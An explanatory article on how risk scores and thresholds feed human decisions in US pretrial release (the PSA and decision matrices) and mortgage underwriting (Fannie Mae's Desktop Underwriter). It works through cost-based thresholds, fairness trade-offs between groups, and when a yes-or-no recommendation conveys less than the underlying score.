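# Risk scores, thresholds and human decisions in pretrial release and lending

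## How a risk score becomes a bail or loan decision

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely an outcome is. Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail, and lenders use them when someone applies for credit. A judge, loan officer or underwriter (the person at a lender who assesses applications) usually makes the final decision. Often that person receives advice such as "release" or "approve" instead of the score itself. The advice depends on whether the score is above or below a threshold, or cut-off.

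Turning a risk score into a yes-or-no recommendation could either increase or reduce the algorithm's influence over the final decision. The recommendation carries less information than the score, but a judge who sees "release" doesn't have to work out what to do, as they would with a score of "4 out of 6".

### Five steps from data to decision

1. Data: someone collects facts about the person, such as past convictions and missed court dates for a defendant, or debts and payment history for a borrower.
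2. Score: a formula combines those facts into a number that estimates the chance of one particular outcome, such as a missed court date or a repaid loan.
3. Threshold or band: a threshold is the score at which the output switches from one option to the other. A band is a range of scores that share a label, such as "low" or "moderate".
4. Recommendation: a rule attaches an action to each band or to each side of the threshold (release, detain, approve, refuse).
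5. Human decision: the decision-maker follows the recommendation or departs from it. A departure is an override.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) distinguishes a score, which only predicts, from a recommendation, which also contains a judgement about what to do at each level of risk. Albright therefore objects to the way people often call everything before the final decision "the algorithm". The same predictions can support many different recommendations. For example, officials who mainly want to avoid needless jailing could set a different threshold from officials who mainly want fewer missed hearings, even if both use the same score.

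Where they draw it matters because a yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways.

| | Too lenient | Too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | The judge releases someone who then misses court | The judge detains someone who would have appeared |
| Lending | The lender approves someone who defaults | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid |

Moving the threshold trades one error against the other, so the right place for it depends on what each error costs. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, write down the lender's version. Let $\omega$ be 1 if the applicant repays on time and 0 if not. Approving the loan is then worth

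$$U(\omega) = c_{TP}\,\omega - c_{FP}\,(1-\omega),$$

where $c_{TP}$ is the benefit of a good loan, $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a bad one, and refusal counts as zero. In this bookkeeping a wrongly refused borrower never shows up as a loss, only as a gain that the lender did not make.

Strict errors are also hard to see in practice. A missed hearing is recorded when a defendant is released, but nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have missed one or whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels. In Albright's model of bail, the judge's incentives also depend on what the public can see. If a defendant misses court or is rearrested, a judge who required no money bail is blamed, but one who required it is not, because the strict choice then looks correct. Detaining someone still has a downside for the judge in the model, since nobody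 can confirm that the detention was right.

### One defendant and the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system that dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges for pretrial decisions, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). It uses nine factors, which are age and eight facts about the current case and the criminal record, but not race or gender. The PSA produces separate scores for failure to appear in court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar.

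In this example, police arrest a 23-year-old for shoplifting. The defendant has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, has never been sentenced to jail or prison, and failed to appear in court once last year. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a scoring sheet from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that helps courts use the tool. A dash means the factor does not count towards that score.

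| Factor | This defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 23 | – | 0 | – |
| Current violent offense | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Failure to appear, past 2 years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
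| Failure to appear, older | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Reported result | | Level 4 of 6 | Level 4 of 6 | No flag |

The last row involves a conversion. Failure-to-appear points run from 0 to 7, and the PSA maps them to six levels: 0 points become level 1, 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, 3 or 4 become 4, 5 or 6 become 5, and 7 becomes 6. The new-arrest score squeezes 0 to 13 points into six levels in the same way. The violent-arrest score ends up as a simple yes or no, with a flag from 4 points upward. Some detail has therefore gone before any recommendation exists, since defendants with 3 and 4 failure-to-appear points get the same level. The judge can recover part of it. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) oblige courts to show the result for each of the nine factors next to the three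 scores. (They also prohibit scoring by hand, simple as the arithmetic is, to avoid human error.)

The PSA produces scores, and a second, local instrument, which many places have called the Decision Making Framework (DMF), turns them into a recommendation. Each jurisdiction writes its own framework, although the PSA scores work the same way everywhere. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a simplified version of the framework in Dane County, Wisconsin. It recommends cash bail, regardless of the other two scores, if the defendant faces certain serious violent charges, was handed over by another jurisdiction, or has a violence flag. For everyone else, it recommends a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise with no money up front, if both of the other scores are below 5, and cash bail otherwise.

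The defendant above scores 4 on both the new-arrest and failure-to-appear scales, so the recommendation is a signature bond. If the same person were 22 instead of 23, age would add two points to the new-arrest total, raising it from 5 to 7 and the level from 4 to 5. The recommendation would change to cash bail, even though the failure-to-appear score would stay the same. A second recent missed hearing would also change the recommendation to cash bail, because it would raise the failure-to-appear points from 4 to 6, which is level 5.

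Another county could treat the same scores differently. The City of New Orleans has used a framework with five risk levels, in which a violence flag raises the defendant by one level instead of leading directly to cash bail. Official advice has also moved away from the Dane County design. *Best Practices in Pretrial* (Alsdorf and Ireland, 2021), a presentation to the county, recommended replacing the DMF and removing detention and money bail from any matrix. The successor, the Release Conditions Matrix, matches scores to levels of supervision and is used only after a judge has decided to release someone. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* calls these levels "presumptive" and rejects the word "recommendations" because judges often know more about the case. The change of word seems to matter less than the change of content, since a presumptive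 level still names an action, which is what separates a recommendation from a score.

The judge then makes the decision, with more options than the two in the simplified matrix. In the Utah courts that Imai and colleagues studied, judges could release a defendant without bail, set low or high cash bail, or keep the defendant in jail with no option to pay. They decided from paper files without a hearing, using the charges, a sworn police statement, any online record search they chose to run and, in some cases, the PSA. Elsewhere, lawyers may also tell the judge about the defendant's job or family. Cash bail doesn't always lead to detention, since some defendants pay and leave. Others stay in jail for unrelated reasons even though the judge required no bail.

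Imai and colleagues also raise a more basic problem with basing a recommendation on a risk score. The score estimates what happens if the court does not intervene, but not what happens if it does. Suppose two defendants have the same high risk of a new arrest, and cash bail would prevent the arrest in one case but make no difference in the other. Any recommendation based on the score alone would be the same for both defendants.

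### One borrower and Desktop Underwriter

The companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy a large share of US home loans from lenders, so lenders care a great deal about which loans the two companies will accept. Each supplies software that assesses applications, called Desktop Underwriter (DU) at Fannie Mae and Loan Product Advisor at Freddie Mac.

An applicant for a fixed-rate mortgage has a credit score of 610, a large down payment, plenty of savings and few other debts. The lender orders a credit report with a score from each of the three national credit bureaus, but Fannie Mae's underwriting software, DU, does not compare these scores with a cut-off. Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) states that scores are "not an integral part" of DU's assessment and that loans that go through it have no minimum score. According to Fannie Mae's own chronology, credit scores were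 the primary measure of creditworthiness when DU appeared in 1995, and the company replaced them with its own risk assessment in 2000.

DU instead analyses the credit report directly, including late payments and how long ago they happened, use of revolving credit, bankruptcies and recent applications for new credit. It also uses facts that a credit score does not cover. Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists several, including the borrower's equity, savings left after closing, debt relative to income, loan purpose and property type. Large savings or a large down payment can offset weaknesses elsewhere. DU combines all this information to estimate the probability of serious delinquency and then issues a recommendation.

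The credit score still affects the price of the loan. It also serves as a hard threshold when a lender underwrites by hand instead of using DU. The minimum is then 620 for a fixed-rate loan and 640 for an adjustable-rate one, with some exceptions. The applicant with a score of 610 would therefore normally fail manual underwriting, but could still get a favourable recommendation from DU because of their savings and down payment.

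That recommendation takes one of four forms: Approve/Eligible, Approve/Ineligible, Refer with Caution or Out of Scope. In the two "Approve" results, the first word refers to credit risk and the second to whether the loan meets Fannie Mae's other rules. The lender receives the recommendation in a report that also lists the remaining steps for the file, according to Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022). An unfavourable result is not always final. For instance, Fannie Mae allows the lender to underwrite an Approve/Ineligible loan manually if it meets the requirements for manual underwriting.

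Freddie Mac's system works similarly but uses fewer labels. According to *Freddie Mac Guidelines*, an explainer on the mortgage site Homebuyer.com, an "Accept" streamlines approval and relieves the lender of some liability, while a "Caution" sends the file to full manual review, where the underwriter must find strengths that offset the risks.

The lender formally makes the decision. Fannie Mae's *Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) requires the lender to approve or decline each application and to document why. But the same policy makes DU the standard by which Fannie Mae judges the delinquency risk of every mortgage it buys, so an underwriter who disagrees with DU also disagrees with the buyer's standard. This policy and Freddie Mac's liability relief both give the lender a reason to follow the automated recommendation, regardless of how informative it is.

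### How much the algorithm decides

Albright places decision systems on a spectrum with four settings. In the first, a human decides without an algorithm. In the second, the human sees predictions but no recommendations on how to use them. In the third, the human sees both. In the fourth, rules based on the algorithm's output determine the decision without a human.

Kentucky's pretrial officers added up a defendant's points on a checklist and converted the total into a risk band: 0 to 5 was low, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. They told judges the band over the phone, but never the points. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could override it by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk". The points and bands stayed the same, so Albright could isolate the effect of the recommendation on judges.

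The fourth setting occurs mostly in consumer credit. Many lenders automatically decide routine online applications for credit cards and small personal loans, though practice varies by lender and an underwriter may still review unusual cases. In pretrial release and the mortgages described above, a person still makes the decision.

DU doesn't quite fit the spectrum. It calculates a probability, but according to Fannie Mae, the lender receives a category and a list of messages. That is a recommendation in place of a prediction, whereas Albright's third setting has both. The difference matters for any claim about influence, because adding advice to a score is not the same change as replacing the score with advice.

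### What the number means

Comparing two scores requires knowing which outcome each one predicts. Pretrial scores usually predict a bad outcome, so a high PSA level means a higher risk of missing court. Lending scores often predict a good one. Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, for example, estimates the chance that an applicant repays on time, and a high consumer credit score helps the borrower. But in lending, DU estimates delinquency, and for pretrial release, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Promoting Success* describes a matrix that presents PSA scores as a likelihood of success.

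A score is calibrated if the outcome happens about as often as the score implies, so that among all cases given 80%, it occurs in about 80%. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* lists a percentage beside each PSA level. Failure-to-appear level 3 is labeled "81% Likely to Appear". If the county releases 200 people at that level and the label is calibrated, about 162 of them will appear as required and about 38 will not. If 60 fail to appear, the actual appearance rate is 70% and the label is too optimistic.

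The same matrix gives 90% for level 1 and 89% for level 2, a difference of one percentage point, while levels 2 and 3 differ by eight points. The levels therefore rank people by risk, but the steps between them are not equal.

Calibration also does not guarantee that a score is useful. If 85% of all defendants appear, a score that assigns 85% to everybody is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whom to release. A score calibrated in one jurisdiction may also not be calibrated in another. In the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA, level 1 had a success rate of about 90%, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research warns that a jurisdiction adopting the tool will not know its own rates until it has collected local data. Until then, officials who mean to set a threshold at an 80% chance of appearing may be setting it at 70%.

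## Setting the threshold

Once officials know what a score means in their own courts, they still have to decide how much risk to accept. The answer follows from what each kind of mistake costs. Let $D$ be the cost of detaining someone who would have complied with the terms of release, and $M$ the cost of misconduct by someone the court releases, such as a missed hearing or a new crime. If the probability of misconduct is $p$, releasing the person has an expected cost of $pM$ and detaining them has an expected cost of $(1-p)D$. Release is cheaper when

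$$pM < (1-p)D, \quad \text{which means} \quad p < \frac{D}{D+M}.$$

The threshold depends only on how bad misconduct is relative to a needless detention. If misconduct is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. In the first case, detaining five defendants who each have a 20% risk would on average prevent one case of misconduct and needlessly jail four people, so the harm prevented would equal the harm done.

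The same formula works for loans. Suppose a loan earns the lender 900 dollars if the borrower repays and loses 5,100 dollars if the borrower defaults. The lender should approve it when the probability of default is below 900/(900 + 5,100), or 15%.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) instead assign a penalty $c$ to every detention, including justified ones, measured in violent crimes prevented. The best rule is then to detain anyone whose risk of violent crime is at least $c$. A $c$ of 0.2 gives the same 20% threshold as before, but officials would reach it by deciding that preventing one crime is worth five detentions of any kind, rather than four needless ones.

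They also prove that choosing $c$ amounts to choosing how many people to detain. If a county has jail space for 30% of defendants and fills it with the riskiest, it has implicitly weighed misconduct against needless detention, even if nobody wrote the weights down. If the least risky person it detains has a 20% risk, the county is acting as though misconduct is four times as bad as a needless detention.

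### Why data cannot choose the threshold

Data can help estimate $p$ and some of the costs, such as the price of a jail bed or the average loss on a bad loan. But no dataset can show how bad a robbery is compared with a week in jail for someone who would have come to court anyway.

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran into this when they looked for a better version of the PSA's violence flag, using 1,891 first-arrest cases from Dane County. They would accept a new rule only if it was very unlikely to do worse than the existing one. When they gave a new violent crime a low enough weight, they could classify some defendants as lower risk and still meet that standard. With the same data but a high weight, their method kept the existing rule.

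The 900 and 5,100 dollars above cover only the lender's gain and loss, although having the costs in dollars can make lending look more objective. Suppose a regulator also counted an 800-dollar benefit to each borrower who gets a loan and repays it. The threshold would rise from 15% to 1,700/6,800, or 25%. If the regulator then added 1,700 dollars for the harm a default does to the borrower, the threshold would fall to 1,700/8,500, or 20%. Loan records could help measure these effects, but someone has to decide whether to count them.

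Applying a single threshold also ignores differences in harm between cases. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that all violent crimes are equally bad and that detention is equally harmful to everyone, although it is worse for people who lose a job or leave children without a carer. Their mathematics would still work if these harms varied from case to case, but they consider individual harms hard to estimate in practice.

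### What happens when the threshold moves

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants with calibrated scores for misconduct, 400 have a risk of 5%, 300 have 15%, 200 have 25% and 100 have 40%. If the court released everyone, 155 would commit misconduct.

| Threshold | Detained | Detained, but would have complied | Released, then misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 210 | 65 |
| 10% | 600 | 465 | 20 |

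The table also works for 1,000 loan applicants, with "refused" in place of "detained" and "default" in place of "misconduct".

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% prevents 45 cases of misconduct but adds 255 needless detentions, or nearly six for each case prevented. That is worthwhile if a case of misconduct is nine times as harmful as a needless detention, but not if it is four times as harmful.

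Even at the higher threshold, 210 of the 300 people in jail would have complied. The score is perfectly calibrated in this example, so this result comes from the choice of threshold. Anyone who sets a threshold of 20% chooses to detain many people who would probably have complied, so a judge who takes "detain" to mean "will probably offend" has misread the recommendation.

### Who sets it for bail

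The PSA's designers and the local officials who write the framework each set thresholds, but the judge can still apply a different standard.

Judges' own standards seem to vary a lot. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 magistrates who hold bail hearings for the more serious misdemeanors in Harris County, Texas. The study set aside the decisions that no good simple model could explain, which were 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. For 17 of the 21, a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and pending cases could reproduce at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

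But each magistrate had a different rule. In matched sets of similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Some of this disagreement comes from magistrates weighing facts differently rather than using different thresholds. Still, whether a county's matrix switches to cash bail at level 4 or level 5 may make less difference than which of two magistrates hears the case.

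### Who sets it for mortgages

Lenders formally set their own mortgage standards, but they depend on the government and on the companies that buy their loans. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), a research and policy organisation, found that government programs, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac directly influenced about 89% of home-purchase loans from 2018 to 2024. Many lenders add stricter rules of their own, called overlays, partly because they may have to buy back a loan that breaks the purchaser's rules.

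The costs behind these standards have changed a great deal. Pew studied borrowers with credit scores of 620 to 699 whose loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought. Among those who fell seriously behind, 55% of those with loans from 2000–2004 eventually defaulted, compared with 5% of those with loans from 2015–2019. The rate fell largely because loan servicers must now look for alternatives before they start a foreclosure.

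By the formula above, if falling behind has become less costly, lenders should accept a higher risk of it. Instead, the average credit score of new borrowers reached a record 742 in 2024. Home-purchase loans to people with scores of 601 to 660 fell from 1.08 million in 2000 to 293,000 in 2024, a much larger drop than changes in the population's credit scores can explain.

Pew concludes that standards are now too tight for this group. The case is fairly strong, but part of the improvement may be due to rising house prices, which let a struggling borrower sell the home and repay the loan. If prices fell for long enough, defaults would probably rise again, and a looser threshold would look worse.

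#### The end of Fannie Mae's 620 minimum

In November 2025, Fannie Mae removed a prominent threshold, the minimum credit score in its Desktop Underwriter software. The software had required a score of at least 620, or an average of at least 620 for people who applied together. In September, the company announced in its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) that the minimum would no longer apply to new loan files created on or after November 16. It confirmed the change and the date on November 5 in *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025).

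Fannie Mae replaced the minimum credit score of 620 in Desktop Underwriter (DU) with a "minimum credit risk standard" based on DU's own evaluation of the borrower's credit history. The new standard is still a threshold, but on a different quantity, and Fannie Mae did not give a number for it in its announcements.

People in the industry disagreed about how much this would matter. In National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*, two mortgage executives predicted the change would help borrowers with little credit history. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae, said it had not relaxed underwriting standards.

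Both could be right. Some applicants below 620 might now pass while others above it fail, and the total amount of risk could stay the same. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as Pew points out, the exact workings of these underwriting systems are not public, whereas applicants could look up the old threshold, crude as it was.

The regulator said the guide's wording had to change as the market moved beyond a single type of credit score. That makes sense, since 620 on one scoring model may not mean the same risk as 620 on another. In April 2026, Fannie Mae changed its policies to allow a competing score, VantageScore 4.0, with a newer FICO score to follow (Fannie Mae, 2026).

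### What one threshold does to two groups

Suppose the 1,000 defendants from the earlier example belong to two groups of 500. Group A has 260 people at 5% risk, 160 at 15%, 60 at 25% and 20 at 40%. Group B has 140 people at each of the first three levels and 80 at 40%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so a score of 25% corresponds to a 25% risk in each. The court applies the same 20% threshold to everyone.

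| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 60 of 500 (12%) | 95 of 500 (19%) |
| Detained | 80 of 500 (16%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |
| Detained, among those who would have complied | 57 of 440 (13%) | 153 of 405 (38%) |
| Released, among those who would commit misconduct | 37 of 60 (62%) | 28 of 95 (29%) |

A person in group B who would have complied is almost three times as likely to go to jail as a compliant person in group A, even though people with the same score are treated the same. Group B has more people with a 25% risk, and three quarters of people at that level would have complied, so more of group B's compliant members end up above the threshold.

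Corbett-Davies and colleagues found much the same pattern in real data from Broward County, Florida. Courts there used COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. Its scores were roughly calibrated by race. Among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. They built a slightly more accurate score from the records of 3,377 defendants and simulated a single threshold that would detain the riskiest 30%. It would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

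Even if two groups have the same average risk, one may have more people above the threshold because it has more people at the extremes. This is why Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard error rates as poor evidence that someone has applied different thresholds to different groups.

Calibration is weak evidence of fairness too, as they show with an invented example. A malicious official wants to release every white defendant while following a rule that detains anyone with a risk score of at least 30%, regardless of race. In both racial groups, 20% of people would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risk scores of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and scores all of them at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the same threshold applies to everyone, but the only people detained are the Black defendants scored at 40%.

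### What separate thresholds would buy and cost

In the example with groups A and B, the court could nearly equalise the error rates by raising group B's threshold to 30%. It would then detain 12% of the people in group B who would have complied, compared with 13% in group A. This would spare 105 people a needless detention, but 35 more would commit misconduct. The court would also release people in group B with a 25% risk but detain people in group A with the same risk.

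Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. The rule that minimises total costs applies one threshold to everybody. If the rule must also detain an equal share of each group, or an equal share of the people in each group who would not offend, the best rule usually has a different threshold for each group.

"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" uses data from Broward County to estimate how much violent crime would rise if a single risk threshold were replaced by rules that equalise detention rates across racial groups, with 30% of defendants detained in each case. Equal overall detention rates would have increased violent crime by released defendants by about 9%, and 17% of the people detained would have been released under the single threshold. Equal detention rates among people who would not offend would have increased violent crime by about 7%. These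 estimates count rearrests, so if police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour, both the risk scores and the estimated increases will reflect that.

In lending, much of the debate goes back to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt et al., 2016), which proposed a standard called equal opportunity. Under this standard, people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. A lender can usually meet it with one threshold per group. A stricter standard, equalized odds, also requires people who would default to have the same chance of approval in every group. That may be impossible with one threshold per group, so the lender may need two for a group, approving everyone above the upper threshold, refusing everyone below the lower one and deciding at random in between.

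Hardt and colleagues tested these rules on FICO credit scores. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity kept 92.8%, and equalized odds kept 80.2%. Approving equal shares of each group kept 69.8%.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" argues that making the lender pay for poor predictions has an advantage. Under equalized odds, the group whose risk is hardest to predict limits performance for everyone, so the lender has a reason to collect better information about that group. With a single threshold, the lender could make good profits while predicting badly for a minority.

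Looser thresholds can also hurt the people they are meant to help. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) used a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to simulate how lending rules would change borrowers' scores. Approving equal shares of Black and white applicants lowered the Black group's average score, because the extra loans went to people who were more likely to default. Equal opportunity did not lower it, and changed the group's scores about as much as the profit-maximising rule did.

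A third approach is to make the rate of misconduct among people who receive the same decision equal across groups. In the example above, 29% of the people detained in group A would have committed misconduct, compared with 30% in group B. Among those released, the figures were 9% and 10%. These gaps are small, but Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that a single threshold generally creates such gaps even if every score is the person's true probability. The average risk above the threshold depends on how each group's scores are distributed there.

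Benger and Ligett worked out how to remove the gaps at the lowest cost. Let $\pi$ be the share of a group that would commit misconduct if released. If the rate is to be $p$ among the people detained and $q$ among those released, then the share of the group to detain must be

$$\mu = \frac{\pi - q}{p - q}.$$

Suppose officials want $p$ to be 30% and $q$ to be 10% in both groups. The court must then detain 10% of group A and 45% of group B, so the gap in detention rates grows from 28 percentage points to 35. The riskiest 10% of group A have an average risk of 31%, so to reach 30% the court would have to swap a few of them at random for people with lower risks, which would be hard to explain to someone jailed because of the swap.

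None of these rules is fair in every sense, and choosing between them is a value judgement, as is choosing $D$ and $M$. A single threshold seems easiest to justify when the score is accurate for everyone and the outcome it predicts is measured fairly. If either is in doubt, fixing the score or the data would address the cause more directly than adjusting the threshold. Using race to set thresholds also raises questions of discrimination law.

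### When high risk does not mean that bail will help

The formula at the start assumes that detention prevents misconduct, which is reasonable for someone in jail but not for someone who has paid cash bail. In the Utah data of Imai and colleagues, judges who had not seen the PSA set cash bail for some defendants whose PSA-based recommendation was also against simple release. Of these defendants, 23% were rearrested within two years.

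Let $p_0$ be the risk of misconduct if the court releases the person without bail, $p_1$ the risk if it sets cash bail and $C$ the cost of setting it. Bail is worthwhile only if

$$p_0 - p_1 > \frac{C}{M}.$$

Suppose $C/M$ is 20%. The court should then set bail for a defendant whose risk it would reduce from 30% to 5%, but not for one whose risk it would reduce from 50% to 45%. A threshold on the risk score could not produce both decisions, because the defendant who should not get bail has the higher score.

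Imai and colleagues propose replacing the risk score with a "triage score", which estimates how likely a defendant is to belong to each of four types.

| Type | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested if given cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Reoffends either way ("hopeless") | Yes | Yes |

A risk score is the chance that a person is "preventable" plus the chance that they would reoffend either way. Two defendants might both have a 40% risk, but one could have a 35% chance of being "preventable" and a 5% chance of reoffending either way, while the other has 5% and 35%. Bail would be far more likely to stop the first from reoffending. The benefit of bail, $p_0 - p_1$, is the chance that the person is "preventable" minus the chance of "backlash", which might happen, for example, if a few days in jail made someone lose their job.

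A triage score requires much more information than a risk score. Nobody sees what the same person would have done both with and without bail, so data can't reveal anyone's type. Imai and colleagues get around this by requiring that the value officials place on what happens under one decision not depend on what would have happened under the other. With that restriction, they can estimate how well a decision rule performs on average without knowing how common each type is.

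They must also assume that no fact missing from their data influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This is plausible in Utah, where the researchers obtained the same files that the judges used. It would be much harder to defend in a court where judges talk to defendants in person. The researchers also need judges to have chosen each option at least sometimes for every kind of case. If judges never release people who face a certain charge, the researchers cannot tell from the data what would happen if they did.

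Finally, officials have to make more value judgements. In Imai and colleagues' simplest version, a risk score requires officials to set only two values, one for how bad it is to impose cash bail and one for how bad a crime after release is. The fullest triage version requires five, including how much to regret setting bail for someone who would have been fine without it. With the four decisions available to Utah judges and no restrictions, officials would have to set 64 values.

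Imai and colleagues offer this as a framework and have not built a triage score for courts to use. Officials choosing between release and cash bail may not need all of it, because with only two options, any set of values that includes regret can be rewritten as ordinary harms and benefits. The important missing number is then $p_1$, the risk if the court sets bail.

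## What a yes-or-no output leaves out

Every case on the same side of a threshold gets the same output, wherever the threshold is set. If a lender approves applicants with at least a 50% chance of repayment, those at 51% and 99% both get "approve". An applicant at 49% gets "refuse", despite being only two percentage points below the one at 51%.

What disappears is the distance from the threshold. A decision-maker who knows something the algorithm doesn't needs that distance, because it determines how strong a new fact must be to change the decision. Judges who use the PSA can see its levels, but Kentucky's judges heard only a band, and a lender who uses DU gets only a category. (An officer's own past approvals and refusals have the same gap, since they don't show how close each decision was.)

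### Two refused applicants with new jobs

Suppose a lender approves applicants who have at least an 80% chance of repayment. The loan officer learns that an applicant has just started a new job, which doubles the odds of repayment (the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default). The score does not take the new job into account.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Score (chance of repayment) | 70% | 30% |
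| Output | Refuse | Refuse |
| Odds of repayment | 2.33 | 0.43 |
| Odds after the new job | 4.67 | 0.86 |
| Chance after the new job | 82% | 46% |
| Best decision | Approve | Refuse |

The officer could use the scores to work out that a new job should change the decision for anyone at 67% or above, but can't tell A from B when the output is only "refuse".

At best, the officer can consider refused applicants as a group. If half of them have a 70% chance of repaying and half have a 30% chance, the average is 50%, and the new job raises it to 67%. That is below the 80% threshold, so the officer should refuse both applicants. The threshold is 80% if a good loan earns 1,000 dollars and a bad one loses 4,000. With those figures, the lender gives up an expected gain of about 118 dollars on each applicant like A, but approving every refused applicant with a new job would lose an average of 667 dollars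 per loan.

Bad news creates the same problem among approved applicants. If someone loses a job and their odds of repaying halve, a score of 85% should fall to 74%, but a score of 98% should fall only to 96%. The officer could try to guess from the file how close each case was to the threshold, but that would mean redoing the algorithm's work.

### Blackwell's result

The statistician David Blackwell proved in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) that one source of information is better than another for every possible decision whenever someone could recreate the second source from the first without knowing the truth. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended his theory to sources with infinitely many possible values, such as a score on a continuous scale.

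For lending and bail, the result means that a decision-maker who reasons correctly never does worse, on average, with the score than with a recommendation based on it, because anyone who has the score and knows the threshold can work out the recommendation and follow it.

The score may add nothing. An officer who has no private information and agrees with the lender's threshold would make the same decisions with either output. The score helps in cases like applicant A's, where the officer's knowledge could change the decision.

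Blackwell also proved that the better source stays better when someone adds the same independent information to both. If the recommendation comes from a simple threshold on the score, the added information doesn't have to be independent. An officer who has the score and knows about the job can still work out the recommendation, however closely the score and the job are related.

The result needs several conditions:

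- The recommendation depends only on the score and on facts the decision-maker also has.
- The decision-maker knows what the score means and how reliable it is.
- They combine it correctly with what they already know.
- They then choose the best action.
- The score does not lead them to gather less information of their own.
- Whoever judges the outcome wants the same thing as the decision-maker.

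### When the finer signal makes decisions worse

Suppose a loan officer approves anyone who seems to have at least a 60% chance of repayment, although the lender's costs justify approving only applicants with at least an 80% chance. When this officer sees "refuse" for a mixed group of applicants at 70% and 30%, they assume each has a 50% chance and refuse them all. If the officer sees the scores instead, they approve the applicants at 70%, and the lender loses an expected 500 dollars on each.

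Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, worked out exactly when extra information can hurt someone who follows a fixed rule. More information never hurts, on average, if and only if the expected loss from the rule, plotted against the person's belief, is a concave curve, which means that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points. The officer's expected loss is zero at 30% and 500 dollars at 70%, so the line between these points passes through 250 dollars at 50%. But the officer refuses at 50% and loses nothing, so the curve dips below the line and extra information can do harm.

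#### Counting the same fact twice

The officer was right to double applicant A's odds only because the score left out the new job. If the 70% already reflected it, the officer would be counting the job twice, and would approve A thinking the chance was 82% when it was really 70%. If the same officer had seen only "refuse", doubling the odds would have given 67%, and the officer would have correctly refused.

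Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled people who make this mistake. In the model, the human and the AI each average a set of clues, and the human treats the two averages as independent even when some clues are in both. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. If $\lambda$ is below one half, the AI's information always helps. If it is above one half, the information helps only when

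$$\tau_A > (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1),$$

where $\tau_A$ is the precision of the AI's information, $\tau_H$ that of the human's and $\tau_0$ that of what everyone knew beforehand. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the error.) Suppose $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are equal and 60% of the AI's clues overlap. The AI's information must then be at least 40% as precise as the human's before it stops doing harm. With an overlap above 75%, the human with AI help never beats both the human alone and the AI alone.

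Judges read the criminal record behind the PSA and underwriters read the credit report behind DU, so the tool's information probably overlaps heavily with the human's in both settings. But the model compares having the AI's information with having none of it, so it does not show that a recommendation is safer than a score. People can double-count a recommendation too. Telling judges and underwriters which facts went into the output, as the PSA's rules require, seems a better remedy than hiding the score.

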